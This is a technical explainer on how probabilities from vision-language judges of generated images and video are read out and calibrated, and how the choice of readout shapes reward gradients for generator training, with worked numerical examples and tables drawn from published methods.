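# Calibrated probabilities from vision-language judges of generated images and video, and what they do to judge gradients

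## What a vision-language judge outputs and what calibration means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes text together with images or video frames and produces text. Researchers use these models to judge generators, which are AI systems that make images and videos from a written prompt. They show the judge a generated image or video, ask a question about it, and turn the answer into a number. Researchers can use that number to rank generators, pick the best of several outputs, or steer a generator's training. If the number is a probability, they can also check its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the judgments it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right.

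In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) put the whole prompt into one yes/no question, "Does this figure show '…'?", and take the probability of "Yes" as the score. For video, they average the score over frames. Narrower questions can be scored the same way. For example, if the prompt is "three red apples on a table" and the generator returns a picture with four apples, one of them half hidden behind the rest, the judge gets the picture and the question "Does the image show three apples?"

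### From logits to a probability

The judge handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors that enter the network alongside the tokens of the question. The network then computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the first word of the answer. The softmax function converts these logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

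$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the judge assigns "Yes" a logit of 5.2 and "No" a logit of 3.0 for the apple picture. The exponentials are about 181 and 20. If the exponentials for all other tokens add up to 10, the probability of "Yes" is 181/211, or 0.86. Leaving the other tokens out gives 181/201, or 0.90, which equals the sigmoid $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ of the logit difference $d = 2.2$. Which number to use depends on the readout; the examples below use 0.90.

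Lin and colleagues' code supplies the answer "Yes" and reads the probability the model assigns to it, so the judge does not have to write anything.

### What a score does for a generator

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. In flow matching, a variant that is now common, training mixes a real picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in varying proportions, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the mixture (Liu, Liu et al., 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction back to $t=0$, with the prompt as an extra input. "Diffusion" here includes flow matching. A picture of 600 by 1000 pixels has 1.8 million colour values (Holderrieth and Shprints, 2026, *Latent Spaces, Neural network architectures*), so most generators work on a compressed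 version, called the latent, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. *Pave-GRPO* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among the image generators of this type, and HunyuanVideo and Wan among the video generators.

The least demanding use of a score is to rank outputs. One can sample eight apple pictures and keep the one with the highest yes-probability, or average the scores of many pictures to compare generators. On prompts that involve counting, Lin and colleagues found an average score of 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.82 for DALL-E 3. Human raters gave them 2.4 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. DALL-E 3 ranks higher on both measures, and choosing a generator requires only the ranking.

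Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. In group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, the judge scores each of them, and each picture's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four apple pictures get yes-probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting the mean, 0.6, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.255, gives advantages of +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. The update makes the denoising steps behind the first two pictures more likely and those behind the last two less likely, and a clipping rule limits the gain from changing these likelihoods too much at once. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of this loop.

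Liu and colleagues had to alter the sampler because a flow matching model normally has no randomness after the starting noise. They add fresh noise at every step without changing the overall distribution of pictures. They also penalize drift away from the original model to guard against reward hacking, where the reward rises while quality or diversity falls. Their reward for counting uses an object detector and a fixed rule, $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so a picture with four apples instead of three scores 0.67. This reward measures how far off the count is, whereas a yes-probability should be close to 0 whether the picture plainly has four apples or forty.

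GRPO needs only the judge's number. Backpropagation uses the inside of the judge as well. The yes-probability is a differentiable function of the pixels, so the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to every colour value, and from there the calculation can continue back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's own weights. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains a video generator this way with a frozen judge. For a reward $R$ and generator weights $\theta$, the gradient is a product of three factors:

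$$\nabla_\theta R = g\,D\,(S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_K)$$

Here $g$ is the derivative of the reward with respect to the pixels of the video, $D$ is the derivative of those pixels with respect to the finished latent, and $S_k$ is the derivative, with respect to $\theta$, of the latent produced by the $k$-th denoising step counted from the end. The training clips have 49 frames of 512 by 288 pixels, or about 21.7 million colour values. People call the gradient dense because $g$ has an entry for each of these values, whereas GRPO has one advantage for the whole clip. A dense gradient can still be wrong, because the chain rule does not guarantee that the large entries fall on the fourth apple. All the entries also shrink when the probability is already close to 0 or 1, which is called saturation.

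The method also needs access to the judge's weights and a lot of memory. To save memory, the sum above covers only the last $K$ denoising steps. *PAN 2* (2026), a video generator whose frozen reward model scores each video on thirteen questions, passes the gradient through only one step, chosen from the last ten of fifty. But training only the final steps fails to improve low-level properties such as symmetry, according to *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025).

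### Calibration, worked by hand

Write $p(X)$ for the yes-probability of a picture $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the picture really shows three apples and 0 if it does not. The judge is calibrated if

$$P\big(Y = 1 \mid p(X) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) uses a similar definition, based on the model's confidence in whichever answer it picks. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Both definitions describe a collection of judgments. The judge gave the four-apple picture 0.90 when the right answer was "No", but that error alone doesn't show that the judge is miscalibrated, since a calibrated judge is wrong on one in ten of the pictures it scores 0.90.

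Here are ten judgments on ten apple pictures. The four-apple picture is number 5.

| Picture | Three apples? | Yes-probability | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 6 | yes | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.609 |
| 7 | yes | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.609 |
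| 8 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 9 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.661 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the judgments into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the form for yes/no outcomes, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) spells out,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar o_b - \bar p_b\big|$$

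where $\bar p_b$ is the mean stated probability in bin $b$ and $\bar o_b$ the share of cases where the answer was in fact "Yes". Of the five pictures at 0.9, four have three apples, so the gap is 0.1. Of the five at 0.2, two do, and the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

This figure is not very reliable with so few judgments. Five pictures can only produce frequencies of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so a bin of five pictures scored at 0.9 shows a gap of at least 0.1 even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. More generally, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased upwards, dependent on the choice of bins, and not guaranteed to converge on the true value with more data.

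The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. The Brier score is the mean of $(p-y)^2$, here 0.225. (Some authors, among them those behind *Calibrate* (2022), sum over both answers, which doubles the figure.) The log loss is the mean of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true answer, here 0.661, and more than a third of it comes from picture 5. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that in expectation the best number to state is the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. If the true chance is $q$ and the judge states $p$, the expected score is

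$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. The first term is the penalty for dishonesty; the second remains however honest the judge is.

### Perfect ranking, bad probabilities

The judge in the table is judge A, and judges B and C score the same ten pictures. Judge B outputs 0.95 for each of the six pictures that have three apples and 0.85 for each of the other four. Judge C outputs 0.6 for every picture regardless of its content, which is the share of the ten pictures that have three apples. The ranking column (AUC) is based on every pair of one picture that has three apples and one that does not. It gives the share of these pairs in which the picture with three apples gets the higher score, with ties counted as half.

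| Judge | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.661 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.291 | 0.790 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

Judge B never ranks a wrong picture above a right one, but its probabilities are the worst calibrated of the three. Its ECE is 0.37 with ten equal bins and 0.31 with five, because all its judgments then fall in one bin. Judge C has an ECE of zero but gives every picture the same probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes the same problem in a classifier that answers "cat" at 70% for every animal in a set where 70% are cats.

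The Brier score penalizes both failures, and *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) separates them by splitting the score into two terms. The calibration term is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The refinement term is large when pictures with the same stated probability have mixed outcomes. Judge A's score of 0.225 is the sum of a calibration term of 0.025 and a refinement term of 0.200. B's score is all calibration, and C's is all refinement. With a few labelled examples, B can be repaired by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, but no remapping helps C because its output contains no information about the outcomes.

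Real models can also rank answers equally well while giving probabilities of different quality. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, by Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, compares ways of wording the instruction when OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses the better of two generated images. The best single wording, a plain average over ten wordings and a weighted average all reached an AUC of 0.897, but their log losses were 0.618, 0.473 and 0.547 respectively. The plain average had the lowest log loss but the highest ECE (0.142, against 0.127 and 0.114 for the other two), so log loss and ECE can rank judges differently. Accuracy can also improve during training while the probabilities get worse. In one image classifier that Guo and colleagues followed, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test data rose.

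Calibration also depends on the pictures used to measure it. If training improves the generator until nine pictures in ten have three apples, judge C's 0.6 is too low by 0.3, even though the judge has not changed.

### A fact in the picture or a preference among people

So far we have assumed that $Y$ has a definite value. That is nearly true for "Does the image show three apples?", but people can disagree about which of two images they prefer. Suppose the judge compares the four-apple picture with a duller one that has exactly three, and 60% of people prefer the four-apple picture for its lighting. The judge should assign that preference a probability of 0.6, even though the probability that the same picture shows three apples is close to 0.

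For preferences, measured calibration depends heavily on where the labels come from. Suppose 60% of people prefer the same option in each of many pairs, and a judge gives that option a probability of 0.6. If each label is the vote of one person drawn at random, the judge is right 60% of the time and measures as calibrated. If the label is the majority's choice, the same judge is right every time and has an ECE of 0.4. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a language task with 100 human labels per item. They built an oracle that states the exact share of people behind each answer. Scored against the majority label, it had perfect accuracy but an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. They propose comparing the stated distribution with the distribution of human votes for each item.

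Raters can also disagree on questions of fact. For example, they may differ over a half-hidden apple. When Lin and colleagues asked people how well pictures matched their prompts, agreement among raters was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But on questions of fact, a sharper judge or a closer look can usually move the justified probability towards 0 or 1. When people's preferences on a pair split sixty to forty, the best possible judge still states 0.6, and its expected Brier score against individual votes is 0.24.

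## Ways of turning a judge's answer into a number

The four-apple picture scored 0.86 or 0.90 depending on whether the calculation included tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Researchers also choose which answer words to count, whether to ask about the whole prompt or one detail at a time, and what to do when the correct answer is "No". Each choice can change the same judge's score for the same picture.

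### Several scores from one answer

Suppose a judge sees a new picture and the question "Does the image show three apples?" For the first word of its answer, it gives a probability of 0.70 to "yes", 0.10 to "no" and 0.20 to everything else, such as "The" or "There". Call the first two $m_Y$ and $m_N$. These readouts are all in use:

| Readout | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard answer | 1 if the judge answers "yes", otherwise 0 | 1 |
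| Yes-probability as a share of the full vocabulary | $m_Y$ | 0.70 |
| Yes-probability renormalized over "yes" and "no" | $m_Y/(m_Y+m_N)$ | 0.875 |
| Logit difference | $\ln(m_Y/m_N)$ | 1.95 |
| Log-probability of "yes" | $\ln m_Y$ | −0.36 |

A hard answer requires only text from the judge, but it treats a yes-probability of 0.51 like one of 0.99. Lin and colleagues measured how this affects results on Winoground, a test with 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. To pass, a judge has to score each picture higher with its own caption and each caption higher with its own picture. Ties count as failures, so a judge giving hard answers has to say "yes" to both correct pairings and "no" to both wrong ones. Their judge, CLIP-FlanT5, passed 15.3% of the examples with hard answers, slightly below the 16.7% that random scores would achieve.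 When they used the probability of "Yes" instead, it passed 46.0%.

They named this probability VQAScore, after visual question answering:

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid \text{image, question containing the whole prompt})$$

VQAScore is also useful for choosing among pictures. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text to Visual Generation* (Li, 2024) compares scorers by using each to rank three to nine candidates per prompt. Ranking by VQAScore raised human ratings two to three times as much as ranking by PickScore or ImageReward, which are trained on human preferences.

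The figure of 0.70 depends on which spellings of "yes" are counted, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are separate tokens. If their probabilities are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, a program that looks up only "Yes" returns 0.45. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds up the spellings, so that $m_Y = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{Y}} P(k)$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of tokens that mean "yes". Leaving out spellings matters less after renormalizing if "no" loses a similar share of its probability. For example, if "No" has a probability of 0.06, the score from the capitalized tokens alone is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.06), or 0.88.

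Ramos and colleagues do not renormalize, because they want an answer that is neither "yes" nor "no" to lower the score. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose a second picture gets 0.72 for "yes" and 0.28 for "no". It scores higher than the picture above without renormalization (0.72 against 0.70) but lower with it (0.72 against 0.875). The difference comes entirely from the 0.20 that the judge put on other words for the first picture. If that 0.20 belongs to answers such as "The image shows three apples", it reflects how the judge phrases its answer, not how many apples it sees.

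The choice also matters for calibration. The judge gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.10. If those are the only two possible outcomes, their probabilities should add up to 1, not 0.80. Renormalizing gives 0.875 and 0.125, which add up to 1 but aren't necessarily calibrated.

The renormalized probability is the sigmoid of the logit difference, so the two always rank pictures the same way. When each answer has a single token, the logit difference is $z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$, because the denominator of the softmax cancels. When an answer has several spellings, one first sums the exponentials of the logits for each answer, then takes the difference between the logs of the two sums. The logit difference has no upper or lower limit, so it can keep changing after the probability has flattened out near 0 or 1.

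Lin and colleagues also varied the phrasing of the question and the answer word. Across sixteen phrasings, CLIP-FlanT5 passed between 40.8% and 46.5% of the Winoground examples, while another judge, LLaVA-1.5, passed between 18.2% and 35.0%. Asking for "true or false" and reading the probability of "True" lowered CLIP-FlanT5's score to 29.8%, and using "Correct" lowered it to 18.0%. Reading the probability of "No" and reversing its sign worked as well as reading "Yes", at 46.3%. A yes-probability therefore depends on the judge, the question and the answer word, so a correction fitted for one combination may not suit another.

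### Longer answers, ratings and stated confidence

If the answer has more than one token, researchers can use teacher forcing. They feed the judge a fixed answer $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and read the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The mean log-probability is

$$\bar\ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln P(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}, \text{image, question}).$$

For an answer of $m$ tokens with mean log-probability $\bar\ell$, the probability of the whole answer is $e^{m\bar\ell}$, the product of the token probabilities, and $e^{\bar\ell}$ is their geometric mean. Lin and colleagues define VQAScore as the product, but their pseudocode uses a PyTorch loss function that averages over tokens by default, which would give the geometric mean. They also count the marker that ends the answer, so "Yes" is two tokens. With 0.70 on "Yes" and 0.98 on the end marker, the product is 0.69 and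 the geometric mean is 0.83. They report that the end marker has only a marginal effect on their results, which are mostly about ranking, but the gap between 0.69 and 0.83 is large for calibration.

Longer answers performed worse in tests. With the question "Does this figure show '…'?", CLIP-FlanT5 passed 44.8% of the Winoground examples when the score was the probability of "Yes" and 17.0% when it was the probability of "Yes it does". The probability of the extra words probably depends more on habits of phrasing than on the picture.

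Another option is to ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and average over the judge's probabilities for the five digits:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(k)}$$

If a judge gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.30, the expected rating is 3.8 and the most likely rating is 4. The expected rating separates pictures that would otherwise tie at 4, provided the judge does not put nearly all its probability on one digit. However, it hides how the probabilities are spread. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that puts half on 1 and half on 5 both produce an expected rating of 3. The expected rating is also not a probability, so it has no calibration in the sense used so far, but the five probabilities can be compared with the shares of human raters who chose each rating.

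The judge can also write its confidence as text, such as "80%". This works with any model that produces text. Lin and colleagues tested two methods in which OpenAI's GPT-4-Vision writes a score for each picture. These passed 36.3% and 34.5% of the Winoground examples, compared with 46.0% for CLIP-FlanT5's yes-probability. The comparison does not isolate the effect of writing a number, because the judges differ as well as the readouts.

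Hard answers and stated confidence need only text, but all the other readouts need token probabilities, which companies that run closed models may withhold. Access depends on the model and can change from one year to the next. In 2024, Lin and colleagues could not compute VQAScore with GPT-4-Vision because its interface did not return token probabilities. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported VQAScore results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in *TOPReward* (2026), Chen, Harrison and colleagues had access to the token probabilities of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an interface lists only a few of the most likely tokens, "no" may be missing, which makes it impossible to calculate the logit difference.

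### Token probabilities against written numbers

TOPReward is a case where researchers chose a token probability over asking for a number. Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how far a robot has got with a task, such as folding a towel, from a video recording. An earlier method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shows a model the frames in shuffled order and asks it to write a progress figure for each one. TOPReward instead shows the video up to time $t$, states that the robot completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is

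$$r_t = \ln P(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{task}).$$

Measuring the probability of the token "True" for longer and longer stretches of the video produces a progress curve. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its average probability at the end of the video differed more between successful and failed attempts than any other token's did.

They tested both methods on recordings of successful attempts, measuring the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. Scores that rise steadily through the video give a correlation of 1.

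| Recordings | Model | Written number (GVL) | Token probability (TOPReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ManiRewardBench | Molmo2-8B | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| ManiRewardBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.32 | 0.94 |

For the two open models, the token probability works far better than the written number. Some of the gap may arise because GVL also shuffles the frames and asks for many numbers at once. For Gemini, the written number works better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format Gemini's interface imposes on every question makes the token probability less accurate. When they added a chat format to the open models, the correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. This supports their explanation, but Gemini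 may also be better at writing numbers.

Any score that always rises over time would get a perfect 1 on this test, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether their score depends on the task description. For 150 successful attempts, the mean of $\ln P(\text{"True"})$ was −1.68 with the correct description and −5.04 with a description of a different task. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006, which differ by a factor of nearly 30. But all 150 attempts had succeeded, so 0.19 would be much too low as a stated probability of success. The log-probability is useful here for comparing videos, and the method doesn't require it to be calibrated.

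To tell successful attempts from failed ones, Chen and colleagues switched to a score that combines two differences in log-probability. The first is how much $\ln P(\text{"True"}) - \ln P(\text{"False"})$ rises between the start and the end of the video. The second is $\ln P(\text{"Yes"}) - \ln P(\text{"No"})$ for a direct question about the full video. On 279 attempts, the combined score reached an AUC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B. GVL reached 0.728 with Qwen3-VL-8B, and Robometer-4B, a model trained to detect success, reached 0.930. Chen and colleagues also used TOPReward to weight the steps of demonstrations when training a robot by imitation. This improved results on all six tasks they tried, for example from 7 to 10 successes out of 10 at picking up a cube.

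They also tried teacher forcing the whole task description, adding up the log-probabilities of its words after the video, but that worked less well. They say this is because, if the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not anyone has peeled it. Similarly, a generated picture of four apples on a table could make most of the words in "three red apples on a table" likely.

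### Splitting a prompt into questions

VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one question. The alternative, question decomposition, uses a separate question for each detail, so the answers also show which details are wrong in the image.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 pick out the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", one question is "are there three dogs?" and the other is "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and a filter removes those on which the two models disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable. The judge then answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers:

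$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{judge's answer}_i = \text{expected answer}_i\big]$$

On 800 generated pictures, TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. CLIPScore, which compares a numerical summary of the picture with one of the prompt, had 0.33.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found two weaknesses in questions of this kind. Some ask about several things at once, like "is there a blue motorcycle?", so a "no" does not show what is wrong. A judge may also contradict itself, answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Their method, DSG, has a language model break the prompt into its smallest checkable claims, turn each one into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on others. For the apple prompt, if the answer to "Are there apples?" is "no", DSG skips "Are the apples red?".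 On a sample of 30 prompts, experts found that 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

TIFA and DSG both count hard answers. Soft-TIFA, by Kamath and colleagues, uses the yes-probability $p_i$ of each question instead. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports both an arithmetic and a geometric mean:

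$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a judge looks at the four-apple picture and gives 0.99 for apples, 0.97 for red, 0.98 for the table and 0.10 for the count of three. The arithmetic mean is 0.76 and the geometric mean is 0.55. Neither is the probability that the picture satisfies the whole prompt, which would be the product, 0.09, if errors on the four questions were independent. The geometric mean and the product rank pictures from the same prompt identically. Across prompts of different lengths they can differ widely, since ten checks at 0.9 each have a geometric mean of 0.9 and a product of 0.35. In a study of eight generators by Kamath and colleagues, the best result according to human labels was 85.3% for single details but only 35.8% for whole prompts.

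*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* also has a second judge from a different model family answer the same questions, and combines its answers in the same way. This gives some protection against gains that appear only in one judge's scores.

The evidence on whether decomposition improves the score is mixed. On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' own set of prompts, Soft-TIFA matched human labels with an AUC of 0.945. VQAScore reached 0.924 and TIFA 0.916 with the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. But they build these prompts from templates, so the prompts split cleanly into parts. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on Winoground. The table shows the percentage of examples that CLIP-FlanT5 passed:

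| Questions | Hard answers | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One question with the whole prompt | 15.3 | 46.0 |
| Separate questions from DSG | 9.8 | 28.3 |

Using probabilities instead of hard answers roughly tripled the result in both rows. Part of the apparent weakness of decomposition in earlier comparisons therefore came from hard answers, and the rest came from the questions. For a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, DSG asked whether someone was happy, whether there was another person and whether there was a phone. A picture with the two moods swapped would pass all three questions.

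*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, 2024) tested how well scores rank pictures by the number of errors in them. TIFA and DSG did not significantly outperform simple measures like CLIPScore, particularly on errors that generators make naturally.

### When the correct answer is "No"

DSG and Soft-TIFA treat "Yes" as the correct answer to every question. This fails for a prompt like "a table with no apples". The natural question is "Are there apples on the table?", and the answer for a correct picture is "No". The correct picture therefore scores close to 0, and a picture full of apples scores close to 1.

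DEPICT removes the fixed answer by asking the judge each question twice, once with the picture and once with only the prompt. Let $v_Y$ and $v_N$ be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the picture, and $c_Y$ and $c_N$ those from the prompt. The correct answer is unknown, but it is either "yes" or "no". If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are "yes" is $c_Y v_Y$ and the probability that both are "no" is $c_N v_N$. The probability that they agree is the sum:

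$$a = c_Y v_Y + c_N v_N$$

If the prompt settles the answer as "yes", so that $c_Y = 1$ and $c_N = 0$, this reduces to $v_Y$, which is Soft-TIFA's score for the question. For "a table with no apples", suppose the prompt gives $c_Y = 0.02$ and $c_N = 0.97$:

| Picture | $v_Y$ | $v_N$ | Score with fixed "Yes" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table (correct) | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Table with apples (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

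Some questions have no clear answer in the prompt. If $c_Y$ and $c_N$ are both 0.5, then $a$ is about 0.5 whatever the picture shows. DEPICT therefore weights each question by how firmly the prompt settles it, and takes the weighted mean:

$$w_k = |c_{Y,k} - c_{N,k}|, \qquad S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon = 0.001$ prevents division by zero. The final DEPICT score is the plain average of $S_{\text{dec}}$ and VQAScore, because separate questions can miss how the parts of a prompt fit together.

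Agreement is not the probability that the picture is correct. If the model assigns "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 both from the prompt and from the picture, agreement is only 0.82. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the same model gives both answers. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to both answers can make an error look like agreement.

The comparison uses one judge, Qwen3.5-27B, for all the methods. The negation column uses NegBench, which has 5,914 photographs with four captions each, one of them correct. Some captions are negative, some positive and some mixed. A method succeeds if it scores the correct caption highest, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The other columns give rank correlations with human ratings of generated pictures. The Soft-TIFA and agreement rows use the same questions and differ only in how they score the answers.

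| Method | NegBench accuracy | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 34.7% | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Soft-TIFA (fixed "Yes") | 19.1% | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | 84.7% | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| Agreement, with weighting | 88.3% | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 |
| DEPICT (agreement and VQAScore) | 86.9% | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Scoring by agreement instead of a fixed "Yes" raises NegBench accuracy from 19.1% to 88.3%. The fixed answer succeeds only 2.6% of the time when the correct caption is negative. Its accuracy is also poor, at 48.3%, when the correct caption is positive, probably because a wrong caption such as "a kitchen with no table" leads to the question "Is there a table?", and the answer for a photograph with a table is "yes". An intermediate rule that uses only $c_Y v_Y$ reaches 66.4%. It stops rewarding such captions but gives no credit for a correct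 "no". VQAScore does well without a special rule because its single question includes the negation.

The effect on agreement with people varies more by benchmark. Compared with a fixed "Yes", the agreement rule raises the correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.546 to 0.671, leaves TIFA160 almost unchanged, and lowers RichHF from 0.636 to 0.612. Outside NegBench, "no" is the expected answer to few questions, at most 4% on any of these benchmarks, so the rule has less to correct. DEPICT has the highest correlation in all three columns, but its lead over the best alternative is statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. Averaging VQAScore with Soft-TIFA does as well as DEPICT on TIFA160 (0.780) and slightly better on RichHF (0.675), but lowers NegBench accuracy to 62.2%.

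The weighting contributes little. Without it, agreement is 0.668 on GenAI-Bench and unchanged at 88.3% on NegBench. The prompt leaves at most 1.4% of questions undecided on any benchmark.

### The same readout with a different judge

Ramos and colleagues also changed the judge behind VQAScore while keeping the formula and the question. Replacing CLIP-FlanT5, from 2024, with Qwen3-VL-4B raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.553 to 0.628 on GenAI-Bench and from 0.483 to 0.607 on RichHF, but lowered it from 0.695 to 0.658 on TIFA160. Newer judges do not always match human ratings better, even within the same series. Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Qwen3.5-27B on all three benchmarks, and on RichHF its correlation was 0.527, compared with 0.656 for Qwen3.5-27B.

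Judges also differ in how widely their scores are spread. With Qwen3-VL-4B, most VQAScores fall close to 0 or 1. Hard answers spread scores even less. DSG, which uses them, gives 31% to 41% of pictures a perfect score, so it cannot rank those pictures against each other. DEPICT's scores with Qwen3.5-27B are more spread out, with 60% to 64% between 0.2 and 0.8, though part of this spread comes from averaging many questions. A wide spread helps with ranking but does not make the scores calibrated.

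Letting the judge reason in writing before it answers pushes the probabilities further towards 0 and 1. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised VQAScore's result from 75.5% to 78.2% on Winoground, where the judge only has to match two pictures with two captions. But on a 600-picture subset of GenAI-Bench, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.712 to 0.664, because many pictures got nearly the same score.

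## How the readout and its calibration shape the gradient

Scores that cluster near 0 and 1 make ranking harder, but they matter more when a generator learns from the judge's gradient. In that case, the readout and its calibration determine how strongly each picture, and each question about it, affects the updates to the generator's weights.

### One direction, three lengths

Take a judge that chooses between "Yes" and "No", with logit difference $d$ and yes-probability $p = \sigma(d)$. The pixels $x$ affect $p$ only through $d$, and the derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. The chain rule gives the gradients of three common readouts:

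$$\nabla_x\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x d, \qquad \nabla_x \ln p = \frac{\nabla_x\, p}{p} = (1-p)\,\nabla_x d, \qquad \nabla_x d = 1\cdot\nabla_x d$$

All three contain the vector $\nabla_x d$ and differ only in the factor in front of it. The last column of the table gives the factor for $\ln p$ after dividing $d$ by a temperature of 3.

| $p$ | $d$ | Factor for $p$ | Factor for $\ln p$ | Factor for $d$ | Factor for $\ln p$, $T=3$ |
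|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.303 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.030 |

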